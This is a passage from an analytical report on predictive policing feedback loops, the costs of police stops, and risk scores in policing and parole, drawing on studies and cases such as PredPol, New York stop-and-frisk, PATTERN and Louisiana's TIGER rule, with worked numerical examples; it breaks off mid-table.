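If 900 of 1,000 patrols go to the first district and 100 to the second, officers discover about 108 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on these raw counts would place 91.5% of crime in the first district. The correction keeps a tenth of the 108 and nine tenths of the 10, leaving 10.8 and 9. This gives the first district 10.8 / 19.8 = 54.5% of crime, which is the correct share. The method gives the same answer for any starting split, as long as both districts get some patrols.

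Thinning also discards about five sixths of the discoveries. The department could instead keep them all and weight each by the inverse of the patrol rate, which is equivalent to counting discoveries per patrol (108/900 = 0.12 and 10/100 = 0.10). Both methods require a log of where officers went, including the visits on which they found nothing. When a model also uses reports, Ensign and colleagues thin only the discoveries.

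They tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm with crime data from Oakland, California, running 300 simulated years for each pair of districts. In one pair, the busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols. The split hovered around that figure with the correction, though with a good deal of noise, but varied widely from run to run and did not settle there without it.

The correction removes only the effect of patrolling a district more often. If officers search people more aggressively in the first district, they will find more crime per patrol, and the corrected data will still show more crime there. Ensign and colleagues concede that their remedies may fail once recorded crime rates stop tracking true ones.

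### Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore in simulation

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They wanted a measure of crime that did not depend on the police, and chose drug use. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

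Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent targeted patrols to Black residents at roughly twice the rate for White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. To test for feedback, they assumed officers would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the squares the algorithm had already flagged.

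PredPol's reply that it did not use drug data is partly fair. The race result is about drug records, and the 20% is an assumption that nobody measured. Another objection is that drug users do not always commit offences near home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from Lum's research group, responds that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. It adds that the feedback result holds wherever the drug crimes took place. This is correct because that result depends only on the assumed extra 20%.

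Akpinar and colleagues tested the vendors' defence by training a similar model on victims' reports alone. They used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, where the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts. (Bogotá is a realistic choice because Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos (2018) describe building a PredPol-type system for the city in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*.) Akpinar's team simulated six years of crimes to match the survey and deleted the unreported ones. After training on about four years of the data, the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime on each of 189 days.

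The district of Usaquén had the highest rate of victims, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. Kennedy had fewer victims, 13%, but a reporting rate of 28%. Usaquén therefore had only 2.3 reports per 100 residents, while Kennedy had 3.6. The model predicted only 20.4% as many hot spots as it should have in Usaquén, and 126.1% as many in Kennedy. Unlike in Oakland, much of the omitted harm here falls on victims who go without protection because their neighbours don't call the police.

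Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares because each square has few reports. If four crimes occur in a square and each has a 13% chance of being reported, there is a 57% chance that the police hear of none, and dividing zero by 0.13 still gives zero. Akpinar and colleagues point out that a full correction would require separate surveys in hundreds of tiny areas.

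People who plan patrols by hand may also fail to allow for differences in reporting rates. An experiment described in *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* (AEA RCT Registry) tests this by paying participants to patrol whichever neighbourhood has more crime, reported and unreported.

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), Semsar, Waters and colleagues compared PredPol with its usual alternative, hot spots policing, which sends officers to the places where recent crime is densest. They ran both on Baltimore crime records for 300 simulated days from January 2019. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood, and the next day's forecast used the detected crimes. The eight settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether the public reported crimes, and whether the simulation covered all crimes or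 only aggravated assaults. The researchers tested hot spots policing with a month of data and with at least a year's.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap in policing between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. The feedback loop affected all three methods. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month version of hot spots policing, and in three under the longer version. By the last day, the longer version was the most accurate in six settings, so PredPol's lead may not last much beyond a year.

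The direction of the bias depended on which crime records PredPol used. It shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most settings when it used all crimes. With all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods whose share of police exceeded their share of crime, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, were White. Even so, Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most of the simulations.

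These comparisons treat the police database as a complete list of Baltimore's crimes. If police had recorded too much crime in some neighbourhoods and too little in others, patrols that followed the same pattern would count as accurate and fair. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge using one reporting rate for every neighbourhood, an assumption that excludes the problem found in Bogotá. The study is better evidence on how the methods compare than on how fair any of them is.

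None of these simulations allows a patrol to prevent a crime. Prevention would have the opposite effect on the data, lowering the count where officers patrol. If patrols cut burglaries in a square from ten to seven, next month's model uses the seven and may send the officers to a square with eight, where the need is smaller. Only field evidence can settle whether patrols mostly discover crime or mostly deter it.

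### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues ran a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day the algorithm and a crime analyst each produced a map with 20 boxes, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. The trial covered 510 days and targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

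In tests in Kent, England, and elsewhere, 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes occurred in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes. Patrols were not following the map under test on those days. The ratio only compares the two forecasts, so an algorithm can beat an analyst even if no crime occurs in most of its boxes on a given day.

On days when officers used the algorithm's map, crime fell by 7.4% at the average amount of patrol time, or 4.3 fewer crimes a week, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts*. The drop with the analysts' maps was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme evaluations, overstates the result by describing the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with the analysts. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham,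 Valasik and Mohler, 2018) explains that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm's drop was larger. The trial reasonably supports patrolling the boxes on the algorithm's map, but it does not show whether the software prevents more crime than a good analyst.

Akpinar and colleagues mention two other trials. One in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. In the other, in Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, and officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. At that rate, patrols would add almost no arrests to the next day's data, so the Pittsburgh results seem to fit deterrence much better than the urn model.

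Brantingham and colleagues later examined arrests in the Los Angeles trial. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third, Foothill.

PredPol's founders carried out this analysis and acknowledge its limits. It compares the software with existing practice, so it cannot show whether existing arrests were biased. Arrests also make up only 1.6% of the roughly 1.5 million contacts the Los Angeles police have with the public each year, and the study had no data on the stops and searches among the rest.

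The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same division, and crimes from both went into the same database. Any distortion would have affected both maps, so much of it would not have shown up in a comparison between them.

### Who lived in the boxes

Reporters at The Markup and Gizmodo could study PredPol's real forecasts because the company had left them on an unsecured server. They analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021, and matched them to census areas of 600 to 3,000 people. In 20 places, most White residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 places, a disproportionate share of low-income households lived in the most-targeted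 areas.

This is good evidence about who would have met more patrols if officers had followed the software. It does not show that the forecasts were wrong, because it compares them with where people live, not where crimes happened. It also does not show what officers did. The Markup filed more than 100 requests for police records, but only one department supplied more than a few days of data on responses to predictions, and those data were too sparse to trust. In the 11 departments that released arrest records, arrest rates in an area were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction there that day. Officers may have ignored the predictions, or patrolled the predicted areas without arresting more people.

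The Markup also describes a 2018 study, led by one of PredPol's founders, of what the software would have done in Indianapolis. Latino residents would have had two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the difference, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt the change and did not send the study to its police clients. Its chief executive said the change would take protection away from the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

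That is a serious argument, since burglaries harm people in those neighbourhoods, as patrols do. But it depends on the records showing where the victims are, which the Bogotá results give reason to doubt. And because their vendor did not give them the study, the departments had little chance to weigh the two harms themselves.

### Setting the label

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, finds strong evidence for hot spots policing but "mixed results" for place-based prediction. Sarasota's real-time pilot began only in February 2026.

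A department that wants to forecast burglary and car theft should train its system on victims' reports and leave out drug offences and other crimes that mostly come to light when officers go looking. PredPol's founders give similar advice, warning that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system switches to data on arrests or discretionary crimes. Each record should also state whether a member of the public or an officer reported the crime. Without this, analysts can't later separate out the crimes officers discovered and correct for patrol time.

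Estimating reporting rates requires a local survey. The Bogotá results suggest using the survey to divide patrols between districts, where rescaling helped, and relying less on the exact boxes predicted within a district where few victims report. A department without a survey can compare each area's records with those of similar areas, as *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes. An unusual pattern is a reason to ask residents what they don't report, but it doesn't measure how much crime is missing, so a department should not use it to adjust the forecast.

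## Counting the cost of police contact

Even with perfect crime records and a perfect forecast, a police department would have to decide what its officers do on the predicted street. If they stop and search people there, many will have done nothing wrong, and a target based on recorded crime leaves out the harm to them. Manski and Nagin (2017), in *Assessing benefits, costs, and disparate racial impacts of confrontational proactive policing*, build a model that includes this harm. Their main example is stop, question and frisk, a tactic in which a US officer may stop and search someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime.

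### A model that charges for innocent stops

Take one group of people in one neighbourhood, such as men aged 18 to 24. Without confrontational policing, a share ρ of them would each commit one crime a year. Police stop a share t of the group, and every member is equally likely to be among them. Manski and Nagin assume that crime falls in a straight line as stops increase, to ρ(1 − t). They also assume that a stop always foils the crime of a would-be offender, and that nothing else does. The cost to society per member of the group is then

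aρ(1 − t)² + bρ(1 − t)t + c[1 − ρ(1 − t)]t

The first term covers completed crimes, which cost a each. The second covers foiled crimes, where b is the cost of arresting and punishing the offender. The third covers innocent people whom police stop, at a cost of c each.

Stops reduce the first term in two ways, by deterring some would-be offenders and catching others, which is why (1 − t) is squared. The third term grows with every extra stop. It also grows as deterrence works, because someone who decides against a burglary joins the innocent people whom police may stop. If a + c is greater than b, which Manski and Nagin think is the usual case, the total is lowest at

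t* = [(2a − b + c)ρ − c] / [2(a − b + c)ρ]

A negative answer means police should stop nobody, and an answer above 1 means they should stop everyone. The table shows the best share of people to stop if a completed crime costs £5,000 and an arrest and punishment together cost £2,000 (both figures are invented).

| Cost to each innocent person stopped | 5% would offend | 10% would offend | 20% would offend |
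|---|---|---|---|
| £250 | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| £500 | 0% | 50% | 86% |
| £1,000 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The best share of people to stop falls as stops do more harm to innocent people, and rises with the amount of crime there would be without stops. A city that needed many stops in a violent decade may therefore need few or none after crime has fallen, even if each stop works as well as before.

Suppose a department leaves c out of its calculation, in a group where 10% would offend and the true cost of stopping an innocent person is £500. The calculation then favours stopping everyone, which ends crime. The true cost of this policy is £500 per head, the same as making no stops, and innocent people bear all of it. Stopping half the group would cost £412.50 per head.

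### Why groups fare differently

In the £500 row, police should stop nobody in the group where 5% would offend and 86% of the group where 20% would. Those stops cut offending in the second group to 2.9%, below the first group's 5%. But 83% of the second group are innocent people whom police stop. If base crime rates differ by race, the policy that minimises society's total cost will put more of the burden on innocent people of one race, even if no officer is prejudiced.

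A common test for police bias can miss this burden. It compares hit rates, the share of searches that find drugs or weapons, across racial groups, and equal rates count as a sign of fair treatment. The National Academies' *Racial Bias and Disparities in Proactive Policing* (2018) describes how police could equalise hit rates by searching young Black men more often, if those men were more likely to carry drugs and the extra searches deterred them from doing so. Among young men carrying nothing, Black men would still be more likely to be searched than White men.

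Manski and Nagin also object to the usual practice of comparing stop rates by dividing one group's rate by the other's. Suppose young Black men average one stop a year and young White men 0.1, roughly as in New York in 2011. If the city then cuts these rates to 0.03 and 0.003, roughly as in 2015, the ratio is still 10, but the difference has fallen from 0.9 stops a year to 0.027. They prefer the difference because it reflects how many more unpleasant encounters innocent Black people have than innocent White people do.

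New York police made 97,296 stops in 2002, 685,724 in 2011 and 22,939 in 2015. The New York Civil Liberties Union counted nearly 5 million stops from 2002 to 2013, and classed as innocent the 88.1% that ended without an arrest or summons. That measure is also a proxy, since an officer can miss a hidden weapon or arrest someone who has done nothing. Black residents made up just over a fifth of the population but accounted for 54.3% of the innocent stops. In 2011, Black men aged 18 to 24 averaged 0.8 innocent stops each.

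The benefit appears to have been small. Manski and Nagin cite one study that found no significant effect on crime and a more thorough one that estimated the 2011 stops reduced crime by 2%. They point out that a 2% reduction would have been worth more in 1991, when the crime rate was much higher, though this assumes that stops would have had the same proportional effect then. More selective stops may do better. A review they cite found that extra stops aimed at illegal guns in violent places reduced gun violence by up to 49%.

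The people who gain from less crime are often not the people police stop. Police stopped almost no older White women, so any fall in crime would have left these women better off. A young Black man who avoided gangs and drug dealing had a lower risk of violence than those who didn't, so he had less to gain from a fall in crime, but police could still stop him about once a year. Manski and Nagin think many such men probably lost overall, but they have no direct measurement of this, and in 2017 they knew of no estimate of c.

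### "Good enough" policing and other replies

*Optimal or "good enough" policing*, Neyroud's commentary for the journal that published Manski and Nagin's model, compares the model with an earlier proposal by the criminologist Ben Bowling. Bowling wanted police to be effective enough against crime and fair enough to keep the public's support, without searching for the best possible balance. He judged that British stop and search failed this standard. Neyroud, who had reviewed Manski and Nagin's paper before publication, welcomes their approach because it weighs several costs and benefits, while most commentators consider one side.

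Bowling's standard is attractive when nobody has measured c, though deciding how many innocent stops are fair enough still puts a value on them. With the invented figures above, a city that stops half of a group in which 10% would offend is acting as if an innocent stop costs £500.

Neyroud also describes ways police could lower c. In a trial in Peterborough, England, police sent uniformed community support officers, who have only some police powers, to crime hot spots, and crime and disorder fell without aggressive searches. In Queensland, Australia, officers who followed a script meant to make roadside breath tests feel fair won more trust from drivers. Neyroud thinks the softer approach suits property crime and vandalism better than knife crime. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, a systematic review, found larger effects when police tried to solve the underlying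 problem at a hot spot than when they simply increased policing there.

The cost of contact also depends on which officer responds. Hoekstra and Sloan (2022), in *Does Race Matter for Police Use of Force*, studied 1.6 million emergency calls in two US cities where dispatchers had no discretion over whom to send. White officers increased their use of force in minority neighbourhoods much more than minority officers did. Black civilians were 55% more likely to experience any force than they would have been if white officers had increased it only as much as minority officers did. Manski and Nagin use one value of c for everyone, so their formula would produce too many stops in any group whose true cost is higher.

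A more basic objection is that adding up costs and benefits is the wrong way to judge the police. Thacher (2019), in *The Aspiration of Scientific Policing*, makes this case against the National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018), whose committee included both Manski and Nagin. He argues that the method ignores moral considerations that are not consequences, and counts some consequences that should carry no weight. For example, an unlawful search seems wrong even if the person searched hardly minds, and a bystander's pleasure at seeing a disliked neighbour searched should not count in its favour. Thacher's argument is a good reason not to let the sum settle every question, but a weaker reason for leaving costs out, because a department that never does the sum still makes trade-offs between crime and stops.

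### What researchers have measured

The effects on trust are clearest among the people police stop. Thacher reports the committee's finding that broad campaigns of street stops and low-level arrests predictably alienate those most directly affected and do not consistently prevent crime. The committee found no scientific evidence that the campaigns reduce trust in the wider community, but warned that there was too little research on community attitudes. Among people stopped on the street in a survey that Manski and Nagin cite, 77.6% of White people and 37.7% of Black people thought the officers had behaved properly.

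The evidence linking police contact to health is mostly correlational. Geller and colleagues (2014), in *Aggressive Policing and the Mental Health of Young Urban Men*, surveyed 1,261 New York men aged 18 to 26 and found more symptoms of anxiety and trauma among those who reported more police contact. *Neighborhood Police Encounters, Health, And Violence In A Southern City* compares stop-and-frisk rates with health and violence across New Orleans neighbourhoods. Neither design can rule out that poverty or violence leads to both more police stops and worse health.

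The evidence on schooling comes from a stronger research design. Legewie and Fagan (2019), in *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, used the fact that New York sent surges of police into different neighbourhoods at different times. In records for more than 250,000 pupils aged 9 to 15, the surges lowered the test scores of Black boys, and the effect grew with age. The surges had no discernible effect on Black girls or Hispanic pupils.

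Some of the best evidence on the benefits of policing concerns the number of officers. In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022) studied 242 large US cities from 1981 to 2018. A city may hire more police when crime is rising, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so they looked at hiring that followed federal grants, whose timing was plausibly unrelated to local crime. A second method corrected for errors in the recorded number of officers, but it protects less against bias from cities hiring in response to crime.

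Each extra police officer prevented 0.06 to 0.1 homicides a year, depending on the method, or one for every 10 to 17 officers. The per capita reduction was about twice as large for Black victims as for White victims. Each extra officer also made 7 to 22 more low-level arrests a year, for offences such as disorderly conduct. Per capita, arrests for liquor violations and drug possession rose 2.5 to 3 times as much among Black residents as among White residents. Arrests for the most serious crimes fell, and the per capita drop was four to six times as large among Black residents. Serious crime also fell, which suggests that extra police reduced it mainly through deterrence.

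One fewer homicide therefore came with roughly 120 to 220 more low-level arrests. Chalfin and colleagues estimate that it also came with 7 to 10 uses of force, four or five of them against Black civilians. They estimate that saving a life costs $1.6 million to $2.7 million, well below the $7 million or more that US estimates commonly assign to a life. But their figure covers only the expense of employing officers. Each low-level arrest would have to do about $25,000 to $36,000 of harm to offset the gap between that expense and the value of the life saved. That seems high for an average arrest, but the comparison leaves out stops that lead to no arrest and the benefit of preventing other crimes.

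The average may hide large differences between cities. In a working paper with the same title, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2020) reported that extra officers saved fewer Black lives, and perhaps none, in cities with large Black populations. Low-level arrests of Black residents rose especially sharply in those cities. This result does not appear in the main text of the published article, so it is weaker evidence than the national averages. None of these estimates measures the effect of using software to move existing officers from one street to another.

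### Scores for individuals

If the main harm of policing falls on innocent people, better predictions about individuals might reduce it. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* supports this with data in which officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. Officers could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks if they had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon.

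In 2013 Chicago police piloted the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom a model rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence. Local commanders were supposed to arrange preventive help or warnings. *Predictions put into practice* (2016), an evaluation by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the research organisation RAND, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The evaluators suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

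Avon and Somerset Police, in England, built at least 23 models, according to Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, a 2026 investigation by Liberty Investigates and WIRED. Some scored people on their risk of committing burglary, missing a court date or suffering domestic abuse. In *Data science*, the force puts the total at 40 to 50 models deployed since 2013, including some that forecast demand for police services. Liberty, the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates, supports a legal case against the force, but the investigation's main performance figures come from police data.

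The burglary model had a precision below 10% for more than three years, meaning that more than nine in ten of the people it flagged as burglars did not offend, as far as police records show. The force says it never deployed the model and that an automated audit kept testing an old file staff had not deleted. If so, officers did not visit anyone because of these errors.

A model that the force does use, in its Offender Management App, performs better. Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) gives its precision as 75.5%, so about one in four people flagged do not offend. Its recall, the share of actual offenders whom it flags, is 33.9%. The force also reports an accuracy of 99.2%, which sounds much more impressive. Together, the three figures imply that only about 1% of the people scored went on to offend. In a population of 100,000, that means:

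- 438 people flagged, of whom 331 offend and 107 do not;
- 645 offenders missed.

A model that flagged nobody would be 99.0% accurate.

The force's published figures include a correlation of 0.71 between this model's predictions and what happened, but its other three figures imply about 0.50, so the figures may not all come from the same test. Another model, for repeat violence by adults, supposedly flags 99.6% of offenders with a precision of 98.5%. Such accuracy is hard to believe in a forecast of human behaviour, and may arise because the inputs include information recorded after the offence. The force also states that none of its tools assess how likely an individual is to commit a crime, but it describes the app's model as measuring "risk of reoffending".

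Missed cases can be as serious as false alarms. The force and Bristol City Council also scored children for their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. Wilding and Burgess report that the scores got worse after the police stopped using council data, because the force wanted one model for five council areas and could not get the other councils to share their data. Staff said vulnerable children were missing from the results. The council stopped using the models in 2023 after staff judged them "not fit for operational use", according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*. Reviewers could not find the source code or the list of variables, and neither body appears to have kept a record of why the models were shut down.

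It is also hard to measure harm to people who do not know the police have scored them. John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, asked in early 2024 how the force was using his data. Police refused to tell him, and only confirmed he was in the app after he hired solicitors. They later said he had a profile but no risk score. A researcher who wanted to estimate c by asking people how their scores had harmed them would first have to find out who had been scored.

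### What precision is worth

A department can still work out how low the cost to innocent people must be for using a score to be worthwhile. Suppose it flags and contacts 1,000 people. Without contact, each would-be offender among them would commit one offence costing £5,000, and contact prevents 20% of these offences. These figures are invented, except for the two levels of precision, which roughly match those of the burglary and offender models.

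| | 10% precision | 75% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend | 100 | 750 |
| Would not offend | 900 | 250 |
| Offences prevented | 20 | 150 |
| Value of prevention | £100,000 | £750,000 |
| Break-even cost per innocent person | £111 | £3,000 |

At 10% precision, contact pays only if it costs each innocent person less than £111. At 75%, the limit is £3,000. In general, for precision p, the limit is

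£5,000 × 0.20 × p / (1 − p)

Raising precision from 10% to 75% multiplies the limit by 27, because there are more offences to prevent and fewer innocent people to divide the benefit among. The limit also depends on how many offences contact prevents. If it prevents 5% of offences instead of 20%, the limit falls to £28 at 10% precision and £750 at 75%. If it prevents none, as RAND's results on shooting victims suggest may have happened in Chicago, no level of precision can justify any cost to innocent people.

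The limit covers everything that happens to a person because of the flag. If officers stop someone six times in a year, the £3,000 limit works out to £500 per stop. The department also needs to know when its precision was measured. If officers were already visiting flagged people and preventing a fifth of their offences, a measured precision of 75% would mean that about 94% of those people would have offended without the visits, because the prevented offences would be counted as false alarms. Missing crime records, which also distort patrol forecasts, can make offenders look innocent.

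The sum still omits officers' time, the effects on families, and the harm of contact to people who would have offended, part of which Manski and Nagin include as b. It also omits the two thirds of offenders whom the Offender Management App's model misses, what officers could have achieved elsewhere, and lost trust, which could make victims less willing to call the police.

Even a complete total would not show who bears the losses. At 75% precision, the 250 innocent people lose £2,000 each, or £500,000 in all, while preventing crime saves potential victims £750,000. The total is positive even though nobody compensates the innocent people for their losses.

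## Setting the target and cut-off for parole

A wrong police score may lead to a few unpleasant encounters for someone, but a wrong parole score can add years to a prisoner's time in prison. Parole boards also hear about only one kind of mistake. Everyone can see the error when a prisoner they release commits a robbery, but nobody finds out when a prisoner they hold would have gone home and found a job.

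Much of the best research on risk scores concerns pretrial release, in which a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge mainly tries to prevent missed court dates and new crimes. A parole board deals with people already convicted, so it may also care about punishment and rehabilitation. Pretrial results therefore apply only partly to parole.

### What the scores predict

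Criminologists were already scoring prisoners for parole in the 1920s (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*). The basic method has changed little. Researchers collect the records of people who left prison some years ago and check who was rearrested or reconvicted within a fixed time. They work out which facts in the records, such as youth or a long criminal history, were associated with reoffending, and give each fact a number of points. Staff add up a current prisoner's points, and the total puts him in a band such as low, medium or high risk.

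Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. They found only one tool in use that relied on advanced machine learning, the one used by Pennsylvania's parole board.

PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice released in July 2019 for federal prisoners, predicts two outcomes. Its general score predicts a return to federal custody or a rearrest within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than driving drunk or drugged, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2020). Its violence score predicts a rearrest for a suspected act of violence, according to a 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. Neither outcome requires a conviction. In the general score, an arrest for shoplifting counts as much as an arrest for robbery, even if prosecutors later drop the case, and a crime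 that nobody reports does not count.

Researchers usually grade these tools by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports values of 0.75 to 0.79 for PATTERN 1.3. That is good for this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of sentencing tools in which studies of more than 500 people produced values between 0.57 and 0.75.

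But AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. If a tool's predictions were half of each person's true probability of reoffending, its AUC would be the same as if they were correct, though any rule that relied on the probabilities would lead to serious errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that few validation studies check whether about 10% of the people with a predicted risk of 10% reoffend.

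### Three tools and their present use

COMPAS, a commercial tool, became the best known of these scores when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. The article reported that COMPAS wrongly marked them as future criminals at almost twice the rate for White defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

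Both claims can be true. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 250 of every 1,000 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend, so a flag indicates the same risk in either group. But the tool also flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40%), and 100 of the 750 in the second (13%). Except in unusual cases, no score can satisfy every measure of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still list COMPAS among the prominent US tools, and say its vendor, now called Equivant, publishes little about how the tool works.

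Prisoners have some control over their PATTERN scores. On the version 1.3 score sheet published by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, a general score of 6 to 39 is low risk for men and 40 to 54 is medium. Completing two or three programmes takes off 6 points, while three or more incident reports add 3. A man with a score of 42 who completes two programmes drops to 36 and becomes low risk, if his violence score is no higher than low.

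Federal prisoners cannot get parole for crimes committed since November 1987, so PATTERN affects their release through time credits instead. Prisoners earn these credits by taking part in approved programmes, and those with low or minimum PATTERN risk ratings can generally use them to leave prison earlier for supervised release or another form of custody. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office in September to run these credits and related programmes. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory of AI systems lists PATTERN as in use since July 2025, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, although the department had released it six years earlier. In its 2023 review, the department called PATTERN a "strong and valid predictor", but it based this on people released in fiscal 2019, whose three-year follow-up ran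 through the pandemic.

ProPublica reported in April 2025 that Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University had built TIGER about a decade earlier to decide which prisoners needed classes, counselling or addiction treatment. Prisoners with higher scores were supposed to get more help. The state started using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018, but board members could still release someone with a moderate score.

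### Louisiana's low-risk rule

The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) took away that choice by allowing the board, since August 2024, to parole only prisoners with a low-risk rating. Another 2024 law ended parole for nearly all new prisoners, so the rule mostly affects people already in prison. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

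The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* sets four conditions for parole eligibility besides the score, although ProPublica describes the score as the sole measure. A prisoner must go three years without a major disciplinary offence, complete 100 hours of pre-release programming if his prison offers it, finish any drug treatment he needs, and complete a course such as literacy or job training. He can meet all four by his own efforts, but most of TIGER's inputs are fixed facts about his past, including his crimes, his age at first arrest, his work history and any earlier parole revocations, and nothing he has done in prison to reform himself counts towards the score.

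The statute requires a "validated risk assessment instrument" that the head of the corrections department has approved, but it does not name TIGER. The department could therefore adopt a tool that gives credit for completed programmes, as PATTERN does, without a new law.

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment before his parole hearing in September 2024. His daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before the hearing, officials wrote that his moderate risk score made him ineligible. In 2021 the board had unanimously paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record. Allen now works full time as a truck driver and had gone nearly four years without a violation when ProPublica interviewed him. His case shows the kind of person the board can no longer consider, but one success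 does not show that the rating was wrong, since most people rated moderate risk may well stay out of trouble.

About 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the state's total, have moderate or high ratings, though some were not eligible for parole anyway. The effect of the score rule on releases is hard to isolate. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) reports 185 releases during Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from 48% to 26%. If that share had stayed at 48%, the board would have paroled about 343 people in the 714 hearings.

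The score rule helps explain the drop in hearings, but not the drop in approvals. Approvals should, if anything, have become more common, because everyone the board could parole after August 2024 had a low-risk rating. New board members and a requirement for unanimous votes are more likely causes. The board's director also says that earlier reforms had greatly reduced the number of eligible prisoners.

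The rule remained in force in 2026. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026), which took effect in August, keeps the low-risk condition for people who committed their crimes as juveniles. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, report that the governor proposed a $798 million corrections budget, 9% more than the state spent in fiscal 2024 after adjusting for inflation. They also cite a report that the increase would come at the expense of $165 million in education funding, so schoolchildren may bear some of the cost.

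### From a probability to a cut-off

A score becomes a decision only when somebody chooses a cut-off. Suppose a board must decide whether to hold a prisoner for one more year. Let p be the chance that he would commit an offence during that year if released, H the harm the offence would cause, and C the cost of holding him. Releasing him has an expected cost of pH. Holding him costs C, assuming that this prevents the offence. The board should therefore detain him when

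pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H

If an offence does $40,000 of harm and a year's detention costs $10,000 (the figures here are invented), the cut-off is 10,000/40,000 = 0.25. If the prisoner's absence also costs his household $6,000 in lost wages, childcare and prison visits, the full cost of detention is $16,000 and the cut-off rises to 0.40.

This matters for everyone whose risk lies between the two cut-offs. Take 300 prisoners who each have a 30% chance of offending:

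| | Household costs left out | Household costs included |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (90 offences) | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
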